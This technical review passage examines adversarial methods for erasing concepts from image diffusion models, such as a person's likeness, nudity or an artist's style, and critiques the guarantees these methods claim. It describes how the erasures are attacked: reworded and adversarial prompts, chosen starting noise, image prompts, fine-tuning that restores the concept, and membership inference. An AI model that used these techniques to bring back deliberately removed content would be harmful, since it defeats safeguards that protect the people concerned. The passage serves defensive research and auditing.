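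Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, argue that earlier nonlinear methods lack formal guarantees. Their method uses an encoder meant to discard the attribute and a decoder that receives it separately, much like the design of Moyer and colleagues. They prove that, under certain assumptions, perfect reconstruction and independence between the code and the attribute are enough to prevent any nonlinear classifier from recovering the attribute. However, this independence must hold for the whole population, which can't be established from a finite sample and trained classifiers without further assumptions.

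### Estimating information from denoising errors

Another approach replaces the trained opponent with the original image model. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information*, call their method MiM-MU. It builds on earlier work showing that a diffusion model's denoising errors, added up over all noise levels, give an estimate of how probable a picture is. The difference between the estimates with and without the concept prompt $y$ measures how strongly the picture $x$ is associated with the concept:

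$$\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x) \approx \tfrac12 \int_0^\infty \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\, \|\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha) - \hat\epsilon(x_\alpha \mid y)\|^2 \, d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the noise level and $\hat\epsilon$ is the frozen original model's noise prediction. If adding "Van Gogh" to the prompt hardly changes the prediction at any noise level, the picture contains little of his style by the original model's estimate. Cheng and colleagues present the formula as an equality, but only the left-hand side can be negative. The two sides agree on average over the original model's pictures for the concept, but may differ for pictures from an edited model.

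Minimising this quantity directly would require gradients through both the original model and the edited one. Cheng and colleagues leave out the most expensive factor and then look for the solution closest to the original model. They arrive at a much simpler loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\|\hat\epsilon_{\text{edited}}(x_t \mid y) - \hat\epsilon_{\text{original}}(x_t)\|^2.$$

When the edited model receives the concept prompt, it should predict what the original model predicts without a prompt. This is ESD's target with $\eta = 0$, although Cheng and colleagues train on a fixed set of concept pictures instead of pictures generated by the edited model. The final loss no longer contains an estimate of mutual information, and the estimate it was derived from was not of $I(C;X)$. That estimate describes how the original model evaluates a picture, while $I(C;X)$ describes whether the edited model's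 pictures depend on the type of prompt.

The paper tests MiM-MU on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects, by erasing one concept at a time. The first and fourth columns give the percentage of pictures in which a classifier no longer recognised the erased concept. The paper defines this measure as the percentage in which the classifier still recognised the concept, but treats higher values as better. The other percentages show how often the classifier recognised concepts that were meant to stay. SalUn updates only salient weights and retrains on data for other concepts. SDD resembles MiM-MU but takes its target from the model being edited.

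| Method | Style erased | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 65.6 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 61.1 |
| SDD | 83.8 | 75.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 | 79.7 | 85.5 | 70.4 |
| MiM-MU | 80.1 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 81.1 | 91.4 | 96.7 | 49.1 |

MiM-MU has the best FID and does little damage to other concepts, without a preservation loss or any retraining on them. But the classifier still recognised the erased concept in almost 20% of the pictures, which would be far too many in a case like Jane Doe's. The erasure was more complete when Cheng and colleagues removed six styles one after another, and at least 92% of pictures were free of each style. By the sixth removal, however, recognition of the concepts to be kept had fallen from 90.9% to 67.5%. The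 method also damaged concepts closely related to the erased one. On a data set of bird species, a classifier recognised the neighbouring species in only 47.5% of MiM-MU's pictures, compared with 78.3% for SalUn, which had retrained on those species.

Unlike a trained opponent, the frozen original model can't lag behind or forget what the concept looks like, but it also can't learn to detect new traces that the editing leaves. Cheng and colleagues did not train new classifiers to tell concept prompts from neutral ones, so their results don't show how much information about the prompt remains.

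### An audit for Jane Doe

A company that has erased Jane Doe by any of these methods could check the result as follows:

1. Freeze the edited model, and write 300 new prompt pairs with and without her name. Use 150 pairs for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing, and keep both prompts of a pair in the same group.
2. Generate ten pictures from every prompt, with the guidance weight and number of steps that users will have. This gives 3,000 training pictures, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing.
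3. Train several new classifiers from different random starts. They should include a copy of the opponent used in training, a large pre-trained image network and a classifier built on face-recognition features.
4. Choose the best one on the validation pictures, and use the test pictures only once.
5. Repeat the procedure on a set with a known leak. For this, take two groups of neutral pictures and replace 10% of one group with the original model's pictures of Jane Doe. The best possible accuracy is then about 55%, and an audit that finds only 50% is too weak to detect a leak of this size.

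Suppose the chosen classifier labels 1,100 of the 2,000 test pictures correctly, or 55%. If the pictures were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 52.8% to 57.2%. But the 20 pictures from each prompt pair are similar, and if the classifier's results within a pair have a correlation of 0.1, the interval widens to about 51.3% to 58.7%. The company can estimate the interval without assuming a correlation by repeatedly resampling whole prompt pairs. The lower end implies a total variation distance of at least 0.026 for prompts of this kind. The upper end limits only this classifier's accuracy, so it doesn't give a maximum for the distance.

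The company should also run a face-recognition system on the 1,000 test pictures from prompts with Jane Doe's name. If the system recognises her in none of them, the true recognition rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This limit is somewhat higher after accounting for pictures that share a prompt. If the new classifier still does better than chance, the company should have someone look at the pictures it classified most confidently, because grey hair can raise its accuracy as well as her face.

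## Prompts and attacks outside the training game

The picture is independent of the prompt type only for a particular set of prompts. FADE, SCORE, DoCo and TEA all train on prompts that name the concept or use closely related words, so even at a perfect equilibrium, the model could still draw the concept in response to another kind of prompt.

### SCORE's claim about every possible prompt

In the SCORE paper, Fu and colleagues claim much more than this. Their Lemma 3.3 states that if $I(C;X) = 0$, then pictures from any distribution of adversarial prompts are also independent of $C$. They argue that these pictures come from the same distribution as before, $P(X \mid C)$. But that distribution is an average over prompts $y$:

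$$P(X \mid C = 1) = \sum_y P(y \mid C = 1)\,P(X \mid y).$$

An attacker who uses different prompts changes the weights in this average, and the result can change with them.

Suppose the edited model treats the word "airplane" exactly like "object". It draws an airplane for 3% of prompts with either word, so $I(C;X) = 0$ for the training prompts. A user types "a large metal vehicle with wings and jet engines, high above the clouds", and the model draws an airplane 95% of the time. If half of the new prompts are descriptions like this and half are neutral, the pictures contain 0.76 bits of information about the prompt type, as much as before erasure.

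The lemma could still hold if $C$ recorded only whether the word "airplane" appears in the prompt. The information would then be zero, because $C$ would be 0 for all the new prompts, even though the model would still draw airplanes on request.

A correct version needs an assumption about how much the two sets of prompts overlap. Let $\bar r$ be the average rate at which training concept prompts produce the concept. If no prompt is more than $k$ times as common among the attacker's prompts as among these training prompts, the attacker's average rate is at most $k\bar r$. With $\bar r$ at 3% and $k = 5$, the limit is 15%. If the attacker always types the same prompt, and it is one of 50 equally common training prompts, $k$ is 50 and the limit is a useless 150%. If the attacker uses a prompt that never occurs in training, no finite $k$ exists and the formula doesn't apply.

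According to Theorem 4.12, attackers who adapt their prompts to earlier results succeed with probability at most $\epsilon$, which shrinks exponentially with the number of queries. The proof sketch relies on the same mistake about prompts, and on the claim that the attacker can only guess $C$ at random. But the attacker already knows $C$, because he wrote the prompt. He wants a picture of the concept, and more queries can't reduce his chance of getting one, because he could always ignore the extra pictures. If each picture has a 3% chance of showing the concept, 100 independent attempts give him a 95% chance of at least one success.

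Fu and colleagues contradict both results in their limitations section, where they concede that "highly novel paraphrases or composite prompts" may still bring out traces of the concept. On a benchmark of jailbreak prompts, they report a success rate of 2.3% against SCORE, compared with 18.5% for ANT and 25.7% for MACE. These differences are large, but the two sentences that report them don't give the concepts or the number of prompts. The 2.3% is also almost six times SCORE's residual concept rate of 0.4%, although the lemma's proof implies that rewording a prompt shouldn't change the rate at all. The two tests may have used different concepts or detectors.

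The paper also claims that SCORE blocks indirect requests, such as "a four-legged pet that barks" for a dog, but gives no success rates for them.

### Searching for prompts that bring the concept back

Several other methods train against an opponent that searches for prompts instead of classifying pictures. Their general objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{c' \in S} \mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}(\theta, c'),$$

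where $S$ is the set of prompt encodings that the search may use, and the loss is large when the model still responds to $c'$ as a request for the concept. The opponent looks for the worst encoding in $S$, and the model then learns not to respond to it. If the search always found the true maximum, this would limit the worst case and not only the average. In practice the search can miss it, just as a trained classifier can fall short of the best possible one.

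RACE searches among small changes to the concept's encoding. AdvUnlearn uses an erasure loss like ESD's but replaces the concept prompt with the prompt its search finds. Searching makes this kind of training slow because it needs its own gradient steps between updates to the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, measured 53 hours for AdvUnlearn and 3.5 hours for ESD on V100 GPUs. TEA's classifier game takes seconds, though on a faster GPU and a different concept.

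S-GRACE, from Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, starts its search from related prompts that a language model has written, and keeps the results close in meaning to the concept. It needs only 32 adversarial examples and 200 training steps, and Yin and colleagues report that it cuts training time by 90%. Like TEA, it changes only the text encoder. Let $a$ be the original encoding of an adversarial example, $b$ the original encoding of the concept and $u$ the new encoding of the example. Apart from a term that protects unrelated prompts, the loss is

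$$\|u - a\|^2 - \alpha\,\|u - b\|^2.$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, the loss is smallest at $u = a + \tfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}(a - b)$, which is $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as far from the concept as $a$ was. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the distance doubles. An example whose encoding equals the concept's is not moved, so the method depends on examples that are close to the concept but not identical to it. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the loss has no minimum.

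AEGIS (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches for an adversarial prompt, as AdvUnlearn does, and for an encoding near the centre of the concept's meaning. This encoding replaces the concept prompt in ESD's target. To limit side effects, AEGIS penalises changes to the weights and applies the same gradient surgery as DoCo. It makes one search step per update and took 4.0 hours in the V100 comparison.

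Both papers tested nudity erasure with the UnlearnDiff attack. The table gives its success rates in percent.

| Method | S-GRACE paper | AEGIS paper |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 80.0 | 73.2 |
| RECE | 65.5 | 72.5 |
| Receler | 42.3 | 64.8 |
| RACE | 47.0 | – |
| STEREO | 31.0 | 14.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.1 | 64.8 |
| S-GRACE | 12.7 | – |
| AEGIS | – | 8.5 |

Each team's method does best in that team's own test. AdvUnlearn's rate is three times as high in the AEGIS paper, probably because Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoising network, whereas AdvUnlearn normally trains the text encoder. STEREO's rate is half as high in the AEGIS paper. With this much variation between tests, the 4-point difference between S-GRACE and AEGIS can't show which is more robust.

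Broader concepts are much harder to erase. The same attack succeeded against S-GRACE 37.6% of the time for violence and 73.5% for illegal activity, and against RACE 68% and 80% of the time. Yin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the wider range of meanings these concepts cover.

### Searching for concepts to protect

In a third kind of adversarial game, the opponent looks for side effects. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, minimise

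$$\|\epsilon_\theta(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_n)\|^2 + \lambda \max_{c_a}\|\epsilon_\theta(c_a) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(c_a)\|^2,$$

where $\theta^*$ are the original weights, $c_e$ is the concept to erase and $c_n$ is a neutral prompt. The opponent chooses $c_a$, the other concept for which the model's noise prediction has changed most, and the model then learns to draw that concept as before.

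Bui and colleagues developed the method after finding that erasing "nudity" affected "women", "men" and "person" much more than neutral prompts such as "a photo". A preservation loss on "a photo" can therefore stay small while the model gets worse at drawing people. In the Jane Doe example, their opponent might find that pictures of other women changed the most.

The first version of the search moved freely through the space of encodings and soon produced little more than coloured backgrounds. Restricting the search to a list of real concepts fixed this, using a technique that makes the choice from the list differentiable. Every update to the model then requires an inner search, and each step of that search compares the edited model's predictions with the original's.

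After the method erased five object classes at once, a classifier still recognised the other five in 55.2% of pictures, down from 78.0% for the unedited model. The corresponding figures were 44.2% for Concept Ablation, 41.2% for ESD and 23.4% for UCE. The method erased the target classes about as completely as Concept Ablation did. On the benchmark of 4,703 prompts, it reduced the share of pictures with exposed body parts from 16.7% to 3.6%, compared with 5.3% for ESD.

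These results cover side effects and ordinary prompts. During training, the classifier does not search for prompts that bring the concept back, so the method has no special protection against them. When other researchers later attacked a version with nudity erased, about half of the attacks succeeded.

### Widening the set of training prompts

That later test comes from *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026). Many erasure methods train on a single phrase, such as "a photo of Henry Cavill". Pham and colleagues instead use about 20 prompts that put the name in different contexts, such as "a photo of Henry Cavill waving", each paired with a neutral prompt in the same context. They call this diversified unlearning and add it to existing methods. The table shows how it changed the robustness of Bui and colleagues' method.

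| Test | Single phrase | Diversified |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity, adversarial prompts (attack success, %) | 46–54 | 39–41 |
| Mario, prompts without his name (resemblance, %) | 38.1 | 33.8 |
| Ten celebrities, noise-based attack (resemblance, %) | 39.6 | 14.9 |

The resemblance figures are ratings by a vision-language model, not success rates. The relative improvement is smallest for prompts that describe Mario without naming him. This makes sense because the extra training prompts vary the context but always include the name, as in "Mario waving".

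More varied prompts don't always improve erasure. With UCE, they made the erasure of Mario less complete, and resemblance on the main benchmark rose from 21.8% to 26.6%. With ACE, another erasure method, detections of exposed body parts rose from 39 to 49. Very elaborate prompts also weakened the erasure of Henry Cavill, probably because the scenery and other people in them diluted the training signal about his identity.

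The choice of prompts seems to matter more than their number. Yin and colleagues wrote 200 prompts related to nudity and measured how far each method's adversarial examples were from the centre of these prompts' encodings:

| Method | Adversarial examples | Distance from centre | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 800 | 188 | 47.0 |
| Receler | 500 | 188 | 42.3 |
| CPE | 608 | 138 | 30.3 |
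| AdvUnlearn | 1,000 | 108 | 21.1 |
| S-GRACE | 32 | 23 | 12.7 |

Across the five methods, attack success falls steadily as the distance shrinks, but the methods also differ in many other ways, and S-GRACE's search explicitly reduces a similar distance.

Training against a classifier may not need to cover every prompt, because the edited model uses the same weights for all of them. A change that removes Jane Doe's face from images generated with the training prompts may also remove it from images generated with similar prompts. Some measurements support this. TEA's attack prompts were not in its training set, yet their average success rate fell from 93% to about 1%. DoCo's samples for "Starry Night" suggest the same, but there are only a few of them.

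This generalisation has limits. In the AEGIS paper, Li and colleagues erased "nudity" with ESD and compared the model's noise predictions before and after. The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" changed considerably, while those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" changed little. ESD trains on one word and has no trained classifier, so the classifier game may do better. But TEA's tests cover explicit content and celebrities, and mostly use prompts produced by an automated search. They don't show how TEA would handle a careful description of a person's face, or a concept as broad as violence.

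Developers could also combine the two games by adding the prompts that a search finds to the classifier's training set as concept prompts. This would extend independence to those prompts, but an attacker could still look for others.

### Attacks that leave the prompt alone

An attacker can also change the picture without changing the prompt, by choosing the random noise from which generation starts. The classifier game averages over this noise, as it does over prompts. If the model draws Jane Doe for 1% of noise samples, whatever the prompt, someone who can choose the noise might get her every time.

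Li, Liu and colleagues compared the robustness of nine methods under five attacks in 2026. Three of the attacks change the text prompt, one adds an image prompt and one changes the starting noise. They used 80 prompts for each of six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style and four kinds of object. Their own method, CeFlune, finds the parts of the network that respond to the concept and fine-tunes only those. The table gives average attack success rates in percent for six of the nine methods.

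| Method | Text prompt | Image prompt | Starting noise | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 43.3 | 90.8 | 86.5 | 61.4 |
| AEGIS | 33.9 | 96.7 | 97.3 | 59.1 |
| ESD | 27.8 | 85.6 | 94.2 | 52.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.2 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 30.1 |
| STEREO | 10.2 | 50.2 | 59.6 | 28.1 |
| CeFlune | 10.0 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 23.7 |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO both train against adversarial prompts and resist attacks on the prompt well. But the other two attacks succeed against them at least half the time, so robustness to one kind of input doesn't fully extend to another.

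Li and colleagues also designed the noise attack. They count an attack as successful if any of 30 pictures shows the concept, so its success rates can't be compared with rates for single pictures. The attack also uses existing pictures of the concept, which may supply some of what the model lost. Without them, its success rate against ESD fell from 95.4% to 60.8%.

AEGIS does much worse here than in its own paper. UnlearnDiff's attacks on it succeeded 72.5% of the time on average across the six concepts, compared with 8.5% for nudity in the AEGIS paper. Even without an attack, the detector flagged 42.5% of AEGIS's pictures from nudity prompts. The detector counted exposed feet, bellies and armpits as nudity, which may explain part of this. CeFlune leads, but erasing parachutes lowered its CLIP score on ordinary captions from 25.8 to 19.6.

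The comparison includes none of FADE, SCORE, DoCo and TEA, so how they would resist the image and noise attacks remains an open question.

### Relearning and what remains in the weights

The people who get a published model can also change its weights. Fu and colleagues claim that SCORE permanently alters the model so that it can't generate the concept in any context. But the classifier receives only pictures, so two sets of weights that produce the same pictures have the same adversarial loss, even if one can no longer draw Jane Doe and the other just ignores her name. The rule that replaces her name with "a woman" achieves independence without changing the weights at all, so the model can still draw her.

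Pham and colleagues similarly distinguish between steering a model towards something else and making the concept itself less likely, and they suggest that diversified unlearning comes closer to the second. The large drop under the noise-based attack fits this, but it doesn't show how easily the model could relearn the concept.

To test relearning directly, Li, Liu and colleagues took six models from which different methods had erased Van Gogh's style and fine-tuned each for 100 steps on pictures in that style. The percentages below are the shares of pictures in which a classifier didn't detect the style.

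| Method | Before fine-tuning | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| CeFlune | 99% | 0% |
| ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune | – | 1.5–18.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 92% | 72.5% |

CeFlune had the lowest average attack success rate of the nine methods, yet its erasure disappeared completely. After 50 steps, the classifier missed the style in only 6.5% of its pictures. Resistance to attacks on the input is therefore poor evidence that the weights no longer support the concept.

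AdvUnlearn's better result probably doesn't mean that it removed more. It changes the text encoder, while the fine-tuning added weights only to the denoising network. That network may have still been able to generate Van Gogh's style but no longer received text encodings that would trigger it. TEA might do well in the same test for the same reason.

The experiment also lacks a control. The fine-tuning pictures showed Van Gogh's style, so even a model that had never seen it would have learned something from them. To measure how much ability remained, the researchers would need to run the same fine-tuning on a model originally trained without any of his pictures. If the edited models learned the style much faster than that model, the difference would come from what erasure had left behind. Li, Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which an erased concept returned after fine-tuning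 on unrelated data. This is stronger evidence that some ability remained, because that data could not have taught the model the concept.

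## The same objective in other models

Training a model against a classifier has uses besides concept erasure. Six years before DoCo, researchers used the same kind of training to hide gender in synthetic records. Others have since used it to remove training examples from image classifiers and toxic text from language models. These methods hide different information and achieve different results. For example, training can hide which photographs of Jane Doe were in a model's training data without reducing the model's ability to draw her.

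### FairGAN and gender in synthetic records

*FairGAN* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) generates artificial census records for training other classifiers. Each record has attributes $x$ and a label $y$ for whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the real data, the share of high earners is 19.9 percentage points higher among men than among women, and a classifier trained on those records reproduces the gap.

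FairGAN's generator receives random noise and a gender $s$, and produces $x$ and $y$. One classifier, $D_1$, compares generated records with real ones, as in an ordinary GAN. Another, $D_2$, receives only $x$ and $y$ and tries to work out the gender. The generator works against both, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of $D_2$. Against the best possible classifiers, it minimises

$$-(1+\lambda)\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_G) + 2\lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_G^{s=1}, p_G^{s=0}).$$

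The paper gives the constant as $-(2+\lambda)\log 4$, but its value doesn't change where the minimum is. The last term is the concept-erasure objective with gender in place of the prompt type. The middle term ties the generated records to a fixed data set, which rules out solutions where both groups drift together.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two divergences can't both reach zero, because the real records depend on gender. Suppose a yes/no attribute is true for 80% of men and 20% of women, with equal numbers of each. At $\lambda = 1$, the objective is lowest at about 56.3% for men and 43.7% for women, so even a perfectly trained FairGAN would leave a gap of about 13 points.

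The table shows the measured gap between men and women, in percentage points. The last two columns are for a linear classifier trained on each data set and tested on real people.

| Training data | Gap in the data | Gap in predictions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 19.9 | 17.8 | 84.7 |
| Ordinary GAN | 18.0 | 17.1 | 83.6 |
| GAN with random gender labels | 0.3 | 15.8 | 83.4 |
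| FairGAN | 4.1 | 4.6 | 82.2 |

Assigning gender at random almost eliminates the gap in the data but hardly reduces the bias of a classifier trained on it, because the other attributes still follow the patterns of the real records. FairGAN changes those attributes as well and loses only 2.5 points of accuracy. But across five generated data sets, the gap in predictions had a standard deviation of 4.2 points, almost as large as the average gap.

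Xu and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict gender from the other attributes. Its error, averaged over men and women, was 15.4% on the real records and 38.6% on FairGAN's, compared with 50% for guessing. An error of 38.6% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.23 between the distributions of those attributes for men and women. FairGAN's records therefore still contained a good deal of information about gender, and a nonlinear classifier might have found more.

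*Fairness GAN* (2018), from the same month, also covers images and offers a choice of fairness criteria. One option applies the fairness loss only to generated samples with a favourable decision, so the model must hide the protected attribute only within that group. The review *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) described growing interest in adversarial methods, but also concerns about them that needed further study.

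### Treating airplanes as fakes

Kong and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, used the GAN's own classifier to stop it from producing unwanted pictures. Their image generators take no prompts. To remove airplanes from one of them, they resume its training with a different definition of "real" and "fake". The real pictures are the training images without airplanes. The fakes are a mixture of generated pictures and real photographs of airplanes:

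$$p_{\text{fake}} = \lambda\,p_G + (1-\lambda)\,p_\Omega,$$

where $p_\Omega$ is the distribution of unwanted pictures. Kong and Chaudhuri prove that the ideal generator reproduces the training data without the airplanes.

At equilibrium, the redaction classifier can still tell airplanes from allowed pictures. Its training targets are softened, such as 0.9 for real pictures and 0.1 for fakes. With these values and $\lambda = 0.8$, the best classifier outputs 0.54 for an allowed picture but only 0.1 for an airplane, whereas a concept classifier at equilibrium would output 0.5 for both. Redaction therefore trains the generator directly to leave airplanes out, and would heavily penalise one that always drew them.

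On CIFAR-10, 13% of the original generator's pictures counted as airplanes. Redaction reduced this to 0.75% after 30 passes over the data, compared with 200 passes in the original training. Kong and Chaudhuri also deleted the airplanes and similar images from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. Airplanes still made up 6.2% of its pictures, compared with 1.2% for the version of redaction they tested against it. Some of the 6.2% may be ambiguous pictures that the classifier had to give a label, as with FADE's object classifier. That version of redaction also used a label classifier's output during training, which probably gave it an advantage in the test.

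They use a simple example to explain why deleting unwanted data may not be enough. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unwanted values are those more than 1.5 from zero. These make up 13.4% of the data. If we delete them and fit a new normal distribution to the rest, its standard deviation falls to 0.74, but 4.3% of its samples are still unwanted. A normal distribution can't stop at 1.5, so the model still produces values beyond that point, even though the data it was fitted to had none.

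Redaction needs the original training data. It uses no prompts, so there is no need to choose what the model should draw when a user asks for an airplane. In methods such as FADE and TEA, that choice depends on the neutral prompt.

### Hiding whether an example was in the training set

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if certain examples had never been in its training data. The ideal result is a model retrained from scratch without them. A common test is a membership inference attack, which DoCo's classifier is meant to simulate. Such attacks can work because models usually perform better on examples they were trained on.

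Di, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, train an image classifier directly against such an attack. They set this up as a Stackelberg game. The unlearner first commits to a model with weights $\theta_u$. An auditor then trains the best attack it can, $\theta_a$, to separate the model's outputs for forgotten examples from its outputs for unseen ones. The unlearner chooses its weights in anticipation of this:

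$$\min_{\theta_u}\; L(D_r;\theta_u) + \alpha\,M(\theta_a(\theta_u), \theta_u).$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary training loss on the retained data $D_r$, $M$ is the auditor's success, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Their algorithm, SG-Unlearn, repeats these steps:

1. Update the model on the retained data.
2. Collect its outputs for the forgotten examples and for unseen ones.
3. Train the auditor, a linear support vector machine, to its optimum on some of these outputs, and measure its success on the others.
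4. Update the model to reduce that success, taking into account how the best auditor would change in response.

Step 4 is the main difference from FADE, whose generator treats the classifier as fixed during each update. The auditor is a support vector machine, so its optimal weights satisfy a known set of equations. Di and colleagues differentiate these equations to calculate how the weights would shift if the model's outputs changed slightly. Because the auditor reaches its optimum at every step, the method also meets a condition that SCORE's convergence theorem only assumes. However, the computation grows with the cube of the size of the auditor's problem, so the auditor has to be simple.

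The CIFAR-10 experiment tested the method by forgetting a random 10% of the training images. The AUC in the table is the probability that the attack ranks a forgotten image above an unseen one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Accuracy, unseen (%) | Accuracy, forgotten (%) | Attack AUC | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 92.9 | 92.3 | 0.508 | 14.9 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 91.1 | 98.5 | 0.546 | 0.5 |
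| Training with random labels | 92.2 | 98.1 | 0.530 | 0.8 |
| SG-Unlearn | 89.4 | 93.5 | 0.513 | 1.5 |

On the attack, SG-Unlearn comes closest to retraining, and it takes a tenth of the time, but it loses 3.5 points of accuracy on unseen images. It also remains 4.1 points more accurate on forgotten images than on unseen ones. An attacker who guessed that an image was in the training set whenever the model classified it correctly would be right 52.1% of the time. The auditor's reported accuracy was 52.0%, so it did no better than this rule. Di and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 5, but none brought the model consistently closer to the retrained one.

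The test also uses the same type of auditor as the training, but a real attacker may know more than that auditor. *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack that compares the outputs of the original model with those of the unlearned one. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026), the attacker must distinguish three groups instead of two. If an example appears to be training data when tested on the old model but not on the new one, the attacker can infer that someone removed it. If a company has already released its model, unlearning Jane Doe's photographs might therefore reveal that she had asked for their removal.

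In *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) introduce SURE. It treats the examples to be forgotten and a validation set from the same distribution as two domains, and trains the network against a classifier that separates its internal representations of them. Farashah and colleagues name SURE as one of the inspirations for TEA. Unlike TEA, SURE hides whether the network was trained on a particular example.

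### Toxic text in language models

Farashah and colleagues also drew on REPO, a method for language models that Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. REPO uses pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. For the prompt "My neighbour is", a pair might be "a worthless idiot" and "a retired teacher". The opponent is a classifier that predicts from the model's internal vectors for individual tokens whether a continuation is toxic. Farashah and colleagues cite REPO as evidence that working on individual tokens is more effective than working on whole sequences when an edit to a language model should stay local.

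This game has a complication that TEA's doesn't. A language model normally chooses the first word of its answer from the vector at the end of the prompt. That vector is the same for both continuations because, as in CLIP's text encoder, later tokens can't affect it. The classifier therefore can't penalise the choice of "worthless" directly. That choice can change only through changes to weights that all positions share, or because of another part of the loss.

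Complete success might not be desirable either. A company that wants the model to stop writing insults probably still wants it to recognise them, so that it can moderate comments or respond sensibly to an abusive message. The model couldn't do this if its vectors for an insult and a compliment were indistinguishable.

REPO targets a kind of behaviour, but when the target is knowledge, such as instructions for making a weapon, a language model may relearn it after removal. *RepSelect*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports that existing methods consistently fail to prevent this, and that brief fine-tuning or a few examples in the prompt can easily recover the knowledge. It attributes the failure to changing representations that the data to be forgotten shares with the data to be kept. Without using a trained opponent, RepSelect tries to isolate what is specific to the forgotten data by collapsing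 the main shared directions in the model's activations and gradients before each update.

A classifier game might also find such specific features, since it is trained on the differences between two sets of data. But it only tests the model's current vectors. Elazar and Goldberg's new classifiers and the relearning experiment with Van Gogh's style both found traces that the original training had missed, so a language model trained this way would need both kinds of test.

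### Why hiding membership is not erasure

The table compares the methods by what the opponent receives and what it tries to find out.

| Method | Opponent | Input to the opponent | Hidden variable | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairGAN | Gender classifier | Generated record | Gender | Gap between men and women; error of a new gender classifier |
| GAN redaction | Real-or-fake classifier | Picture | None; unwanted pictures should be absent | Share of unwanted pictures |
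| SG-Unlearn | Membership attack | Model's outputs | Whether an example was in the training set | Attack success compared with a retrained model |
| SURE | Domain classifier | Internal representation | Whether an example is in the set to be forgotten | Similarity to unseen examples |
| REPO | Token-level classifier | Internal token vectors | Whether a continuation is toxic | Toxicity of the model's text |
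| FADE and TEA | Concept classifier | Picture (FADE) or token vectors (TEA) | Whether the prompt contained the concept | Residual concept rate and attack success rate |

An experiment by Di and colleagues shows that a membership test can still pick out forgotten images when a model has completely lost the ability to classify them. They removed a whole class of images from CIFAR-10 instead of a random sample. A model retrained without that class classified none of its images correctly. Yet the auditor could tell the forgotten images from the test images 99.4% of the time, because the model responded so differently to them. SG-Unlearn lowered this to 98.1%, which was further from the ideal by their own standard.

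A fairer test would compare the forgotten images with unseen images of the same class. The retrained model would probably respond to both the same way and pass. But a model that recognised both equally well would also pass, so passing doesn't show whether the ability is gone.

Suppose there are 200 similar photographs of Jane Doe, and 100 of them were in the image model's training data. The company edits the model until its denoising errors have the same distribution for both groups. An attacker who sees only these errors can then do no better than chance at guessing which photographs the company used, but the model may still draw her 95% of the time when a user asks for her. Conversely, even if no prompt could make a model edited with DoCo produce her face, unusually low errors on the 100 training photographs could still reveal that the company had used them.

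Even a model retrained without any of the 200 photographs might still be able to draw her. Kong and Chaudhuri's generators produced some kinds of flawed pictures that did not occur in their training data. An image model could similarly combine features learned from other women into a face that looks like hers.
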